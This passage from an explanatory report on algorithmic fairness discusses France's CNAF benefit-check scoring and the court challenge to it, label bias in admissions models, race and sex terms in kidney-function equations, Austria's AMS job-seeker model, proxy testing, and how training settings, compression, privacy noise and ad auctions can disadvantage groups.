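The factors multiply. For example, a household might receive over €1,400 a month, including more than €250 of in-work benefit, and have a partner without a job and a child over 19. In the second version, its odds are 2.9 × 2.6 × 1.3 × 2.1, or about 20.6, times those of a comparison household with a ratio of 1 on all four inputs and the same answers on all other inputs. If the comparison household's risk is 5%, the first household's is about 52%.

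CNAF gives two explanations for the odds ratios for benefit amount. Households with large payments often receive several benefits with interacting rules, so they have more opportunities to make a mistake. Their mistakes also exceed €600 more easily, which the agency acknowledges is a mechanical effect. The odds ratios therefore combine what happens in these households with an effect of the €600 threshold CNAF used.

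Refitting the model with a different target would help to separate them. For example, CNAF could count errors above a fixed percentage of what a household is due. CNAF's *Réunion du 4 novembre 2025 d’un groupe de travail du comité d’éthique* (2025) records that when a working group of the ethics committee discussed the effect of a €1,000 target, the agency replied that measuring it would mean building a complete new model and a disproportionate amount of work. A rough comparison using the existing inputs seems well worth having and would require only another logistic regression on 12,000 files, although selecting and reviewing new inputs would take time. A €1,000 target would probably tilt the model further towards households on higher benefits, because a household on €150 a month could not reach that sum in six months.

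A reasonable argument for counting in euros is that large overpayments cost the public more and leave households with larger debts to repay. This argument fits the aim of recovering money better than it fits CNAF's broader aim of paying every household the right amount.

### The dispute over the French model

CNAF's main defence is that it kept a sensitive input only when the benefit rules could explain its link to overpayments. The agency left out sex because no benefit depends on it, and the address for a similar reason. It excluded nationality even though some rules differ for foreigners. It also excluded records of earlier checks and of how often people phoned or logged in. It kept older children in the model because a child who earns more than 55% of the minimum wage no longer counts as a dependant, and because several benefits end when a child reaches 20 or 21. The agency says it included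 having an inactive partner because households forget to report a new job.

These explanations are plausible for children and partners. For the amount of benefit, part of the explanation is that larger payments reach the €600 threshold more easily. That justifies using the amount as an input only if CNAF has a separate reason for the threshold.

The agency also argues that the alternatives have side effects. Households with no income make fewer mistakes when declaring their income, so the model flags them less often than households with low and changeable earnings. Choosing files at random or by the largest payments would mean checking households without income more often. Random selection would also be wasteful by the agency's standard, because about 82% of the files chosen would contain no overpayment that met the target. But it would give every household the same chance of a check, which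 some of the agency's critics want.

In October 2024, fifteen organisations led by La Quadrature du Net, a French digital rights association, asked the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, to stop the scoring. Amnesty International's *France* (2024) describes the system as treating disabled people, single parents and people in poverty with suspicion. La Quadrature du Net (2026) reports that ten more organisations had joined by January 2026 and that the Défenseur des droits, the national rights ombudsman, had supported the discrimination claim in an opinion to the court. The original case concerns the earlier model. If the court rejects that case, the claimants ask it to find that the scoring became unlawful when the 2026 model replaced the earlier one.

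La Quadrature du Net's *Mémoire en observations*, a brief dated 30 January 2026, alleges two kinds of discrimination. The first is direct discrimination, which means treating someone worse because of a protected characteristic. French law protects family situation and vulnerability arising from a person's economic situation, and the brief lists the inputs related to these characteristics that have an odds ratio above 1. According to the claimants, CNAF replied that it needs this information to calculate benefits. They answer that counting someone's children to calculate a payment does not treat that person worse, but counting them to select the household for a check does.

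This answers CNAF's argument well, as the claimants report it, but CNAF also relies on an exception for criteria that are necessary and appropriate to a legitimate aim. Some items on the claimants' list are weaker than others. For example, they object to the odds ratio of 1.9 for maintenance payments from a former partner, but the same ratio applies to households that declared receiving maintenance and to those that declared receiving none. Together these households make up 55% of the sample, so the input cannot be singling out separated parents who receive maintenance.

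The second claim is indirect discrimination, in which a neutral-looking criterion disadvantages a protected group without adequate justification. The evidence is an internal CNAF study from October 2025 that compared the 5% of households with the highest scores to all recipient households. According to La Quadrature du Net, single parents, especially women, were over-represented in the top 5%, as were households with incomes up to the minimum wage, couples with at least one foreign partner, and households in which the claimant or partner had a non-EU nationality.

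The claimants report that CNAF dismissed its own study as neither reliable nor significant. They reply that the study covered every recipient in 2024, so sampling error cannot explain the result. They add that the model led to checks on about 1.9% of households in 2021, nearly all of which would fall within the top 5% of scores. They infer that the over-representation is unlikely to disappear among the households checked.

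CNAF's own figures support this inference for single parents. Under the old model, single parents made up 43% of the top 5% of scores and 49% of the top 1%, so they were more concentrated where checks were most frequent. In the new model, their share of the top 5% is 43% before pre-filling and 40% after. Yet being a single parent does not itself raise the score. On the input for partners' work, about 98% of single parents fall into the reference category, which has an odds ratio of 1.

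The random checks found a qualifying overpayment in 31% of single-parent files, against 18% of all files, and single parents accounted for 27% of all such overpayments. They therefore head about 16% of recipient households (27% × 18 / 31). Their share rises from 16% of households to 27% of the target cases and at least 40% of the top scores. A ranking can produce the increase from 27% to 40% even if every score is accurate. Many households with overpayments have middling scores, while those that combine several risk factors get the highest scores, and single parents probably combine them more often. If an agency checks only the top of the list, single parents therefore bear a larger share of the checks than their share of the overpayments.

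Part of the difference between 31% and 18% may come from the €600 rule, if single parents receive larger payments than other households. The study's comparison also covers only selection rates, so it cannot show whether the model wrongly flags one group more often than another. There is less evidence on nationality. The working group asked CNAF to repeat its analysis of single parents for nationality and disability.

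The 2026 model does not use disability benefits as an input, although La Quadrature du Net lists them among the factors that raise a score. CNAF considered including them but dropped them when it selected inputs by their statistical value. According to the claimants' brief, families who receive an allowance for a disabled child are still over-represented in the top 5%.

The parties also disagree about whether the score is in effect an automated decision, which European data protection law restricts. CNAF points out that 37% of files with scores of 0.9 or more under the old model went unchecked for a year, which suggests that officials exercise some judgement. But the record of the same meeting describes checks on the top 1% as almost exhaustive. La Quadrature du Net wants the French court to refer the case to the Court of Justice of the European Union and expected a public hearing in spring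 2026. A search in December 2026 found no ruling.

### When the label is a human judgement

CNAF's inspectors could compare a file with the benefit rules, but an admissions office has no comparable way to find out how good an applicant was. A model for admissions therefore usually learns from the scores that staff gave earlier applicants. If the staff favoured men, the scores used as labels will be biased towards men. Isley and colleagues studied how much of this bias the model learns, using 1,112 applications to a master's programme in public policy.

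Admissions officers had scored the applications from 4 to 20, and the researchers treated these scores as the truth. They then created biased labels by adding a random amount, b points on average, to each man's score and subtracting a similar amount from each woman's. They converted the résumés, essays, references and transcripts into text embeddings, long lists of numbers that represent a document's content, and fitted a model to predict the biased scores. Finally they used language models to write a male and a female version of each application, changing names, pronouns and other cues, and compared the predictions. They showed that the average difference has a simple form:

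B = B₀ + D × S

B is the average predicted score of the male versions minus the average for the female versions. B₀ is the same difference for a model that predicts the true scores. D is the advantage that the labels give men over women, here 2b. S is the change in the probability that an applicant is a man, given the model's inputs, when the cues switch from female to male. The formula assumes that the error in the labels depends only on the applicant's sex.

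S was 0.91, close to its maximum of 1, because the embeddings revealed sex almost perfectly even though the researchers had left it out of the inputs. B₀ was −0.64 ± 0.56. If the labels give men one extra point and take one from women, the formula gives a bias of −0.64 + 2 × 0.91, or about 1.2 points in favour of men. At the largest advantage tested, b = 2.5, admitting the top 20% let in almost no women. If the inputs had revealed nothing about sex, S would have been zero and the added advantage would not have affected B.

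The negative B₀ is the more surprising result because it means a model can favour women even when it learns from labels without the added bias. The researchers attribute this to relevant information missing from the inputs. Suppose officers award two points for public service, which 60% of women and 30% of men have done, but the inputs don't capture it. The best prediction from a model that can infer sex adds 1.2 points for women and 0.6 for men. Changing "he" to "she" then raises the prediction by 0.6 points, even though no officer considered the applicant's sex.

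Amazon's experimental hiring model marked down résumés containing the word "women's", and most people blamed biased hiring records. Isley and colleagues point out that missing information about job-relevant qualities could also have caused this. The two causes need different fixes, since correcting the labels would not supply the missing information.

The researchers' own remedy is to choose the inputs more narrowly. With the admissions staff, they drew up a rubric of 396 measures that officers consider important, such as coursework, grades and work experience, and had language models score every application on each one. A model fitted to these scores showed virtually no difference between the male and female versions, whatever the bias in the labels. The scores still carried some information about sex, but far less than the full embeddings did. A model using the scores could tell a random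 man from a random woman about 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A model using the embeddings could do so over 99% of the time, and 81% of the time even after the researchers had removed names, pronouns and similar cues from the text.

The rubric model also produced the most balanced admitted classes and those with the highest true scores. Adding the embeddings to the rubric made predictions of the biased labels more accurate but predictions of the true scores less accurate, because the extra information helped the model reproduce the favouritism. Averaging the predictions for the male and female versions eliminated the measured difference but produced weaker classes with fewer women. The difference it removed was a tilt towards women that came from the missing information. After accounting for the rubric measures, the researchers found no significant gap between men's and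 women's real admissions scores.

The experiment covers one programme, and its "true" scores are human judgements. A rubric also doesn't change what the system is trained to predict. The hospital program would still have predicted cost if its inputs had been a careful list of diagnoses, and it might have given too little weight to illnesses on which hospitals spend less when the patient is Black. Isley and colleagues simulated a similar problem by adding points to the labels of applicants who had studied economics, business or engineering, subjects in which most students were men. The rubric model again gave the male and female versions the same score. But the quality of the admitted class fell as the added points increased, because the rubric included the applicant's subject.

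## Input variables, categories and group adjustments

The admissions rubric that Isley and colleagues tested worked by limiting what the model could learn about an applicant. An agency that instead uses whatever is in its database can build in an assumption about a group. An input may record group membership directly or act as a proxy for it. It may also sort people into categories that fit some of them badly, so that the system treats them as something they are not.

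### Race in kidney-function estimates

Doctors judge how well kidneys work by the glomerular filtration rate, the volume of fluid they filter from the blood each minute. Measuring it directly is slow, so laboratories estimate it from creatinine, a waste product of muscle that builds up in the blood when the kidneys fail. In 2009 an American research group, CKD-EPI, published an equation that many laboratories adopted. For a man with more than 0.9 milligrams of creatinine per decilitre of blood, it was

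estimate = 141 × (creatinine / 0.9)^−1.209 × 0.993^age × 1.159 if Black

A 50-year-old man with a creatinine level of 3.6 has an estimated kidney function of 18.6 if the laboratory records him as not Black, and 21.5, which indicates healthier kidneys, if it records him as Black. *Care of Adults with Advanced Chronic Kidney Disease* explains that patients in the United States can start to collect waiting time for a transplant once the estimate falls below 20. With the same blood test, he therefore qualifies only if he is recorded as not Black. In effect, a Black patient's unadjusted estimate had to fall below 17.3 (20 / 1.159). If a patient's unadjusted estimate falls by two units a year, getting from 20 to 17.3 takes about 16 months.

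The case for the multiplier is based on direct measurements of filtration. In the studies used to develop the equation, Black participants filtered about 16% more on average than others of the same age, sex and creatinine level. An equation that ignores a real difference will be wrong on average for at least one group. A falsely low estimate also does harm, because doctors may withhold a drug or reduce its dose.

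Critics reply that race is a crude stand-in for whatever causes the difference. Creatinine depends on muscle mass and diet, among other things, and these vary widely among people recorded as Black. The original multiplier also came from one particular population and may not suit others. *Evaluation of race-free eGFR equations in individuals of different ethnicity* notes that CKD-EPI's Black participants were African Americans, whereas a European consortium recruited Black participants in France, Ivory Coast and Congo. Laboratories can get closer to the cause by also measuring cystatin C, a blood protein that depends less on muscle.

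In 2021 CKD-EPI refitted the equation without race. For the same man it becomes

estimate = 142 × (creatinine / 0.9)^−1.200 × 0.9938^age

which gives 19.7 whatever his race. This lies between the two old answers because the group refitted the whole equation. Merely deleting the multiplier would have given everyone 18.6. Refitting did not remove the error, however. In the developers' own test data, the 2009 equation put Black participants about four units too high and was nearly right for everyone else. The 2021 equation puts Black participants about four units too low and others about four units too high. The choice between them is partly a choice about which patients should bear the error, and for transplants, where a high estimate costs years of waiting, the old distribution was hard to defend.

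In June 2022 the body that runs the American transplant system ordered hospitals to use race-neutral estimates for new registrations. That order did not help Black patients already on the list. A further rule, in force from January 2023, told transplant centres to give them back the time they had lost. *A Single-Center Assessment of the Race Neutral eGFR Calculation*, which dates the requirement to July 2022, followed what happened to 274 eligible Black patients at one hospital:

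| Outcome by April 2024 | Patients |
|---|---|
| Received waiting time back | 109 |
| Lacked the necessary laboratory records | 104 |
| Already transplanted | 26 |
| Removed from the list | 26 |
| Died | 9 |

The 109 patients gained 2.7 years on average, though half gained 1.7 years or less and one gained 21. Almost as many patients gained no time because nobody could produce an old enough blood test. One hospital may not be typical, but the obstacle is general. An agency can delete a group term quickly, but compensating the people the term affected depends on records that the agency may never have kept.

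The change looks much smaller across a whole population. *Impact of Adopting the Race/Ethnicity-Free 2021 CKD-EPI Equation on Cardiovascular Risk Stratification* compared the equations on 21,617 adults in Amsterdam. The new equation lowered estimated kidney function for African Surinamese and Ghanaian participants and modestly raised the number classed as having kidney disease, but both equations classified nearly everyone the same way. This is compatible with the American result because most people in a general population are far from any cut-off. An auditor who checked only overall agreement would have missed the patients for whom the multiplier made a difference.

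### The Austrian job-seeker model

Austria's public employment service, AMS, used group terms to predict how employers would respond to a job seeker, whereas the kidney multiplier corrected an estimate of something inside the patient's body. In *Das AMS-Arbeitsmarktchancen-Modell*, Holl, Kernbeiß and Wagner-Pinter (2018) document the logistic regression they built for AMS. Job seekers went into a high-prospects group if their estimated chance of at least 90 days of unsubsidised work in the next seven months was above 66%. They went into a low-prospects group if their estimated chance of at least 180 days within two years was below 25%. Everyone else went into a middle group.

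The published equation for the seven-month chance starts from a constant of 0.10 and adds or subtracts a number for each characteristic:

| Characteristic | Coefficient |
|---|---|
| Woman | −0.14 |
| Care duties (counted for women only) | −0.15 |
| Aged 30 to 49 | −0.13 |
| Aged 50 or over | −0.70 |
| Health impairment | −0.67 |
| Citizen of another EU country | +0.16 |
| Citizen of a non-EU country | −0.05 |
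| Apprenticeship or vocational school | +0.28 |
| Higher school certificate or degree | +0.01 |
| Worked less than 75% of the past four years | −0.74 |

One example is a man with Austrian citizenship in his thirties who finished an apprenticeship, works in services, lives in a district with the best job market and has been out of work briefly in one of the past four years, which adds 0.65. His sum is 0.10 − 0.13 + 0.28 + 0.65 = 0.90, which gives him a 71% chance, even if he is raising three children alone. A woman with the same profile has a 68% chance without care duties and a 65% chance with them. The model therefore places the father in the high group and the mother in the middle group.

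The size of the results table confirms that the model had no input for men's care duties. If every characteristic could combine with every other, there would be 108,000 possible profiles. Holl and colleagues give 81,000, which is the total if only women can have care duties. *Information That Matters* (2024) also lists care duties as an input only for women.

The equal-treatment ombud asked AMS to explain the deductions. AMS replied in *Beurteilung Arbeitsuchender mithilfe eines Algorithmus* (2019) that the coefficients only reflected its observation that employers hired fewer women and older people. It had found that care duties affected women's chances of work but not men's. It added that women who had been unemployed for a long time gained points relative to men. AMS also correctly noted that using young Austrian men as the reference group changed no one's result. If women had been the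 reference group, men would have received +0.14.

The defence is reasonable as a description, even if it partly describes employers' prejudice, but AMS meant to use the result to distribute help. The deduction for women would not necessarily have meant less help for them. The agency planned to concentrate its more expensive support on the middle group, so the mother in the example might have received more help than the father. AMS reported that women were over-represented in the middle group and under-represented in the other two, especially the high one. Older people were over-represented in the low group, where the agency wanted to offer cheaper counselling more often than costly training. The deductions for age and ill health were more than four times as large as the deduction for women, though public criticism of the model often began with its treatment of women.

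The plan also assumed that expensive support does less for people with poor prospects, but the regression had not tested this. Eppel, Huemer and colleagues tested it in *Die Eignung des AMS-Profiling als Instrument für einen effektiveren Einsatz arbeitsmarktpolitischer Maßnahmen* (2022), a study for the Vienna Chamber of Labour and the trade union federation. They worked out which group the model would have assigned to people unemployed between 2014 and 2017, then compared those who had received support with similar people who had not. Wage subsidies and job-creation projects raised later employment more in the low group than in the middle one. Training added more days of work in the middle group, though the proportional gain was greater in the low group. The researchers suspect that the agency had looked at how many people found work after a programme. More people in the middle group do,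 but more of them would also have found work without it.

A policy can hurt women even when sex is not one of its inputs. *Performativity and Prospective Fairness* (2023) describes an invented labour market in which 60% of women and 20% of everyone else have care duties, and these duties are the only reason women do worse. An Austrian-style policy gives support to people at medium risk and denies it to women with both care duties and little education. The gap in long-term unemployment grows from 12 to 17 percentage points. Because the numbers are made up, the result shows only that this could happen, not that it would have happened in Austria.

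AMS conceded in its letter that indirect unequal treatment was possible where poor prospects excluded someone from a subsidy, but considered it justified and limited by its special programmes for women, older people and others. No court decided whether AMS was right, as the case concerned data protection. According to the Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2023), Austria's highest administrative court, the data protection authority prohibited the system in August 2020, with effect from January 2021, unless AMS had a suitable legal basis by then. A lower court overturned the ban in December 2020, and the higher court set that judgment aside three years later. On 1 September 2025 the lower court again found for AMS, because its advisers kept the final decision. According to the ruling, quoted in PPC Land's *Austrian court rules employment algorithm complies with GDPR Article 22*, they were "authorized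 or even obliged to deviate" from the score.

In autumn 2020, Austria's Public Employment Service (AMS) deleted the data and everything it had developed for its algorithm, losing most of an investment of about €2.5 million. Its head, Johannes Kopf, said it would not revive the project (VOL.AT's *Court Sides with AMS on Algorithm*). Eurofound's *Austrian Court (BVwG) rules Public Employment Service (AMS) Algorithm Complies with GDPR* (2025) describes the later judgment as supporting the tool's continued use, although the tool no longer existed.

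### Categories and defaults

Before a model can use a characteristic, someone has to decide which categories it has. The Austrian model put people with a higher school certificate in the same category as university graduates. Both groups received +0.01, much less than people with an apprenticeship. Suppose the true chance of work is 45% for the certificate holders and 61% for the graduates, and the groups are the same size. A prediction of 53% would be correct on average for the category, but eight points too high for the certificate holders and eight points too low for the graduates. An auditor can find this error by comparing predicted and actual outcomes within finer categories than the model uses, provided the agency has kept the original answers.

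The ombud had objected to the broad groupings of age and nationality. AMS declined to discuss them, saying they concerned the availability and relevance of data, not equal treatment. But the groupings can also affect equal treatment, because they determine whose differences the model can take into account, and the people disadvantaged by the averaging may share a protected characteristic.

Some people fit none of the categories a system offers. The 2021 kidney equation dropped race but kept sex, with two options. For women, it divides creatinine by 0.7 instead of 0.9 and multiplies the final estimate by 1.012. A 50-year-old with a creatinine level of 3.0 has an estimate of 24.5 if recorded as male and 18.4 if recorded as female, which fall on opposite sides of the transplant cut-off. The male estimate here is 34% higher, a larger gap than the race adjustment ever produced. The usual justification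 is that men have more muscle on average. Either option may give a poor estimate for a transgender patient whose muscle mass has changed with hormone treatment.

If a benefits form allows a child to belong to only one household, two separated parents who share care equally will appear as one parent with a child and one without. The second parent's claim for a child's bedroom then looks like an error. The assumption that a family lives at one address thus enters the model through a drop-down menu that the engineers may never have seen.

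Designers also have to decide how to handle missing answers, and the easiest choice is to fill them with zero. In the Austrian equation, someone recorded as having hardly worked loses 0.74. A young man who had just arrived after four years of steady work abroad would have no Austrian employment record, so filling the gap with zero would lower his estimated chance from 52% to about 35%, as if he had hardly worked. Holl and colleagues point out that a gap in the records does not show that a person was out of work, and they built separate models for young people, migrants and people with interrupted careers. There were 96 models in all, covering two target periods, four populations and 12 stages of unemployment. According to the documentation, the estimates for these groups are only partly valid. But separate models keep the uncertainty visible, whereas filling in zero would hide it by treating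 missing information as a fact about the applicant.

### Testing for proxies

Low literacy in Rotterdam's welfare model and living close to one's parents in the Dutch checks on student grants both correlated with a migration background, though neither mentions it. An auditor who has the system's inputs, and a record of the protected characteristic kept apart from them, can look for such proxies in three steps:

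1. Fit a second model that predicts the protected characteristic from the inputs, and test it on files it has not seen. *Unlawful Proxy Discrimination* (2024) calls how well this works the inputs' proxy capacity. If the second model does no better than guessing, the inputs probably reveal little about the group.
2. Find the inputs responsible, by trying each one alone and by removing each one in turn. Some proxies work only in combination, which is why both are necessary.
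3. Within each group separately, check whether the input still predicts the outcome that the system is meant to predict.

In the second step, an average can hide a revealing answer. *Now You See Me Now You Don't* (2026) therefore proposes checking each value of an input. A value counts as a proxy if the probability that someone with it belongs to the group reaches a chosen limit, T:

P(Z = 1 | X) ≥ T

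Here X is the input's value, and Z equals 1 for members of the group. The hypothetical city from the first section, with 1,000 applicants born locally and 1,000 born abroad, shows why this helps. Suppose 200 applicants have a foreign school certificate, and 190 of them were born abroad. Someone who knew only whether an applicant had one could guess the birthplace correctly 59% of the time, hardly better than tossing a coin, and the correlation is only 0.30. Yet the probability that an applicant with a certificate was born abroad is 95%.

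Suppose too that 600 applicants have an income that changes from month to month, and 500 of them were born abroad. Variable income has a stronger correlation with birthplace, 0.44. The third step separates the two inputs. The table gives the share of applicants with errors on their forms:

| | Foreign certificate | No foreign certificate | Variable income | Stable income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Born in the country | 10% (1 of 10) | 10% (99 of 990) | 30% (30 of 100) | 7.8% (70 of 900) |
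| Born abroad | 20% (38 of 190) | 20% (162 of 810) | 30% (150 of 500) | 10% (50 of 500) |
| Everyone | 19.5% | 14.5% | 30% | 8.6% |

In the bottom row, both the certificate and variable income seem to predict errors. Within each group, however, the certificate makes no difference. It seems predictive only because most of its holders were born abroad, so a model that uses it is generalising from birthplace. Variable income predicts errors in both groups, presumably because a changing income is harder to declare. A strong correlation with a protected characteristic therefore does not by itself prove proxy discrimination. If the city had judged the inputs by that correlation alone, it would have rejected variable income, the more useful input, and kept the certificate.

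Passing the third step does not clear an input completely. If investigators examine variable incomes more suspiciously, they will find more errors there in both groups, and the problem will be in the label. Small samples can also be misleading. Only ten people born locally had a foreign certificate, so one more error would have doubled their error rate. An input may also predict the outcome in only one group, as AMS said of care duties. Someone must then decide whether to apply it to both groups, one or neither.

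*Unlawful Proxy Discrimination* argues that a proxy can be unlawful even if it reveals only part of a protected group, so an auditor should check subgroups, such as migrant women over 50. However, checking many subgroups makes false alarms more likely. With 15 inputs, four protected characteristics and five subgroups of each, there are 300 comparisons, and a test with a 5% false alarm rate would flag about 15 proxies by chance. To guard against this, the auditor can search for candidate proxies in half the files and test them in the other half.

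A system's decisions about real people may not show whether it is biased. *On Explaining Proxy Discrimination and Unfairness in Individual Decisions* (2025) uses the example of a lender that never receives a car loan application from a single woman. A rule that approves car loans for single people and a rule that approves them for single men would give the same answer to every actual applicant, though only the second mentions sex. The paper proves that such a pair, one biased and one not, can exist whenever background facts tie a protected characteristic to other inputs. To tell the two loan rules apart, an auditor has to read them or submit an invented application from a single woman.

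### Removing an input

The city can drop the foreign certificate without losing accuracy if the model has nothing else to learn from it. When an input is partly a proxy and partly useful, *Now You See Me Now You Don't* recommends altering it rather than dropping it, using a function fitted to make its values less revealing while keeping most of their predictive value. A simple version is to merge a rare, revealing answer into a broader one. This brings back the problem of coarse categories, so the city would have to check whom the merged category misdescribes.

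Deleting a useful input can make a disparity worse. Suppose the city's model also uses postcodes, which completely separate people born abroad from people born locally. The model flags anyone whose predicted risk is above 15%, and the city investigates everyone flagged. When variable income is an input, the model flags the 600 people who have a variable income, who make up 50% of people born abroad and 10% of people born locally. An official notices the gap, sees that variable income correlates with birthplace and deletes that input. Using only postcodes, the model now predicts a 20% risk for everyone born abroad and 10% for everyone born locally, so it flags everyone born abroad and no one born locally. The gap grows from 40 percentage points to 100, and the city investigates 400 more people to find 20 more errors.

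Income had allowed the model to distinguish among people born abroad. Without it, the model could no longer identify the 500 with stable incomes as low risk. Real postcodes rarely separate groups so neatly, so the effect would usually be smaller. Deleting an input can also have the opposite effect if the model mainly relied on that input to infer who belonged to the group.

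## Training objectives, model settings and decision thresholds

After an agency has chosen the target, labels and inputs, its engineers still decide how heavily training penalizes each kind of mistake, how complex the model can be and what score triggers action. These settings rarely involve a group explicitly, but they can make a model less accurate for one group than for another, even when every record is correct.

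### How fitting can favour a majority

Suppose that 90% of a council's clients need 10 hours of care a week and 10% need 20. The files record every client's need correctly, but the model has no inputs and must give everyone the same prediction, p. A common choice is to minimise the average squared error:

0.9 × (10 − p)² + 0.1 × (20 − p)²

The minimum is at the average, 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 20 = 11. This prediction is one hour too high for the majority and nine hours too low for the minority. Better data would not change the prediction, because the files are already accurate and representative.

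Using a different measure of error would change the prediction. Minimising the average absolute error gives a prediction of 10, which is right for the majority and 10 hours too low for the minority. Minimising the error of the worse-served group gives 15, which is wrong by five hours for everyone and raises the average squared error from 9 to 25. An engineer who accepts the software's default error measure is choosing one of these outcomes, perhaps without noticing.

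### Capacity, regularisation and early stopping

A model's capacity is the amount of detail it can represent, and a single number has almost none. Suppose the council adds an input, x, that equals 1 for the minority and 0 for everyone else:

prediction = a + c × x

The program can now set both a and c to 10 and predict everyone's need exactly. However, a very detailed model may memorise the peculiarities of the few minority files it is trained on and predict badly for new clients.

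Regularisation reduces that risk by penalising large weights. If the program minimises the average squared error plus 0.09 × c², the best value of c falls from 10 to 5, and a rises to 10.5. The model's predictions are then wrong by half an hour for the majority and four and a half hours for the minority. If the two groups were the same size, the same penalty would produce an error of about 1.3 hours for each. The smaller group has the larger error because increasing c improves the predictions for only a few people, while the penalty on c is the same whatever the group's size.

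Engineers also limit memorising by stopping training early. Many fitting programs improve a model in small steps, and each step depends mostly on the groups that contribute most to the average error. Suppose the model keeps a separate prediction for each group, and both predictions start at 11 hours. If each step removes 90% of the majority's remaining error, it removes only 10% of the minority's, because the minority has a ninth as many files. After ten steps, the majority's error is practically zero, while the minority's is still 3.1 hours and takes until step 21 to fall below one hour.

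Training for longer can therefore help a small group, provided the model is not memorising. *Bias in Pruned Vision Models* (2023) reports that relatively long training times produced both higher accuracy and less bias in models that classified celebrity photographs.

### Compression

Engineers compress large models to run them on cheaper machines. Pruning removes weights or whole layers, and quantisation stores the weights less precisely. In *Characterising Bias in Compressed Models*, Hooker, Moorosi and colleagues (2020) tested how compression affects different groups, using models that decided whether a celebrity in a photograph had blond hair. They trained 30 models at each level of compression to separate its effect from chance. Pruning 95% of the weights reduced overall accuracy only from 94.73% to 93.39%.

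The table gives their error rates for the full model and the rates after pruning, worked out from the relative increases they report.

| | Men, full model | Men, pruned | Women, full model | Women, pruned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All errors | 2.37% | 2.95% | 7.15% | 8.91% |
| Non-blond people labelled blond | 0.93% | 1.39% | 4.12% | 4.38% |
| Blond people missed | 62.65% | 67.92% | 19.09% | 26.78% |

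The researchers emphasise the middle row, where the rate rose by 50% for men and 6% for women. They connect this to the scarcity of blond men, who made up 0.85% of the training images, compared with 14% for blond women. But the increase for men was less than half a percentage point, total errors rose by about a quarter for both sexes, and the share of blond people missed rose more for women. The evidence is clearer for age, where total errors rose by 36% for people not labelled as young in the dataset and by 21% for those who were.

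In a more recent test on speech recognition, Kolluri, Kampouridis and Shekhar (2026), in *Pruning for Efficiency, Paying in Fairness*, removed layers from the part of a system that processes sound, then retrained the part connecting it to a language model. Removing two of 32 layers lowered the overall word error rate, roughly the share of words transcribed wrongly, from 21.6% to 21.1%, but raised it from 27.2% to 28.1% for Black speakers. An engineer who checked only the overall rate would have missed this increase.

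With eight layers removed, the error rate reached 51.0% for Black speakers and 26.5% for Asian speakers, widening the gap from 13.5 to 24.5 points. This heavy pruning roughly doubled both groups' error rates, however, so the ratio between them stayed close to two. Accent gaps in English, Danish and Dutch recordings did not clearly widen. The researchers trained each version only once, so chance in training may explain part of the 0.9-point rise for Black speakers.

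Other recent results cast doubt on the general rule that compression harms whatever is rare. In *The Asymmetric Harms of LLM Compression*, Wu, Semenova and colleagues (2026) applied 11 compression methods to three language models. Mild compression preserved common and rare facts at similar rates, while stronger compression tended to lose a larger proportion of the common ones. They also found that the overall bias score could stay stable while bias shifted in opposite directions for different groups. *Weight Pruning Amplifies Bias* (2026) summarises a similar finding by Hua and colleagues. Across 50 quantised models, overall scores changed by between −1.1% and +1.6%, while differences between groups reached 18.6%.

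The choice of test also affects whether compression appears to increase bias. *How Quantization Shapes Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) found that quantisation made generated answers less fair but barely affected a measure based on the models' probabilities. The survey *Toward Fair Speech Technologies* (2026) reports that compression can reduce bias by removing cues to group membership, but it also cites a case where pruning sharply widened the gap between women and men. An agency therefore has to measure each group's errors again after compressing a model.

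### Privacy noise

To limit what a model can reveal about any one person, the usual method of differential privacy changes each training step:

1. For each case, the program calculates a gradient, the change in the weights that would most quickly reduce the error on that case.
2. It shortens any gradient that exceeds a fixed length, S, by multiplying the gradient by S divided by its length. This step is called clipping.
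3. It adds up the gradients, adds random noise and adjusts the weights.

Cases that the model has not yet learned tend to have long gradients. If gradients are clipped to a maximum length of 1, a gradient of length 3 keeps a third of its influence, while one of length 12 keeps only a twelfth.

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2019), in *Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy*, measured average gradients of about these lengths early in training on handwritten digits. They had made the digit 8 rare by cutting its training images from 5,851 to 500. Without privacy protection, the model recognised 97% of 8s and 99% of 2s, a common digit. Clipping alone or noise alone reduced accuracy on 8s to 93%. Together they reduced it to 77%, while accuracy on 2s fell only to 98%, and training for longer did not close the gap. Clipping weakened the signal from the rare digit, and the noise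 then obscured much of what was left.

The same pattern appeared when the researchers classified the sex of people in photographs, using 29,500 lighter-skinned and 500 darker-skinned faces. In a test with wildlife photographs, the model still recognised reptiles well although they were relatively rare, so rarity was not the only factor.

The training images were the same with and without privacy protection, so the privacy setting caused the additional errors, although more images of 8s would have helped. *Private and Fair Machine Learning* (Demelius, Kowald and colleagues, 2025) also cites later studies that found this effect when groups were balanced.

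Demelius and colleagues' own experiments support the finding only in part. Privacy protection significantly widened the gap in accuracy on four of six datasets. An earlier study had suggested that engineers could avoid this by choosing the other training settings specifically for private training. When Demelius and colleagues tried this, the accuracy gap narrowed on three datasets, and privacy's effect disappeared on one of them, but the gap did not narrow significantly on the other three. The results also varied with the measure. In census data on income, privacy widened the gap in accuracy but not the gap in how well the model ranked people.

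### Objectives that follow cost or clicks

Whenever a user loads a page, an advertising platform runs an automatic auction to decide which advert to show. The result depends on each advertiser's bid and on the platform's prediction of how the user will respond. The advertiser chooses who is eligible to see its advert, but the platform's objective determines which of those people see it.

In *Algorithmic Bias?*, Lambrecht and Tucker (2018) ran a Facebook advert in 191 countries for careers in science and technology, aimed equally at men and women over 18. Facebook showed it 2.53 million times to men and 1.98 million times to women, or 28% more to men. Among people aged 35 to 44, the difference was 45%.

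A program that chose viewers only by click rate should have favoured women, who clicked on 0.167% of the adverts they saw, against 0.131% for men. Women's education, employment and equality in each country did not explain why men saw the advert more either. The researchers attribute the gap to other advertisers, especially retailers, paying more to reach women because women make many household purchases. Rival bids are secret, so this explanation relies on separately collected price data. The researchers also found that three other platforms showed a similar advert more to men than to women.

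Scientific American's *Science Career Ads Are Disproportionately Seen by Men* reports that a click cost about 12 cents for both sexes, while an ad view cost a small fraction of a cent more for a woman than for a man. Even a small difference can have a large effect on a program that minimises cost. If a man's click always cost 12.0 cents and a woman's 12.1, a program with enough men available would buy clicks only from men. Prices in real auctions vary from one user to the next, so the skew is partial. Someone reading the program's code would have found only an instruction to keep costs low.

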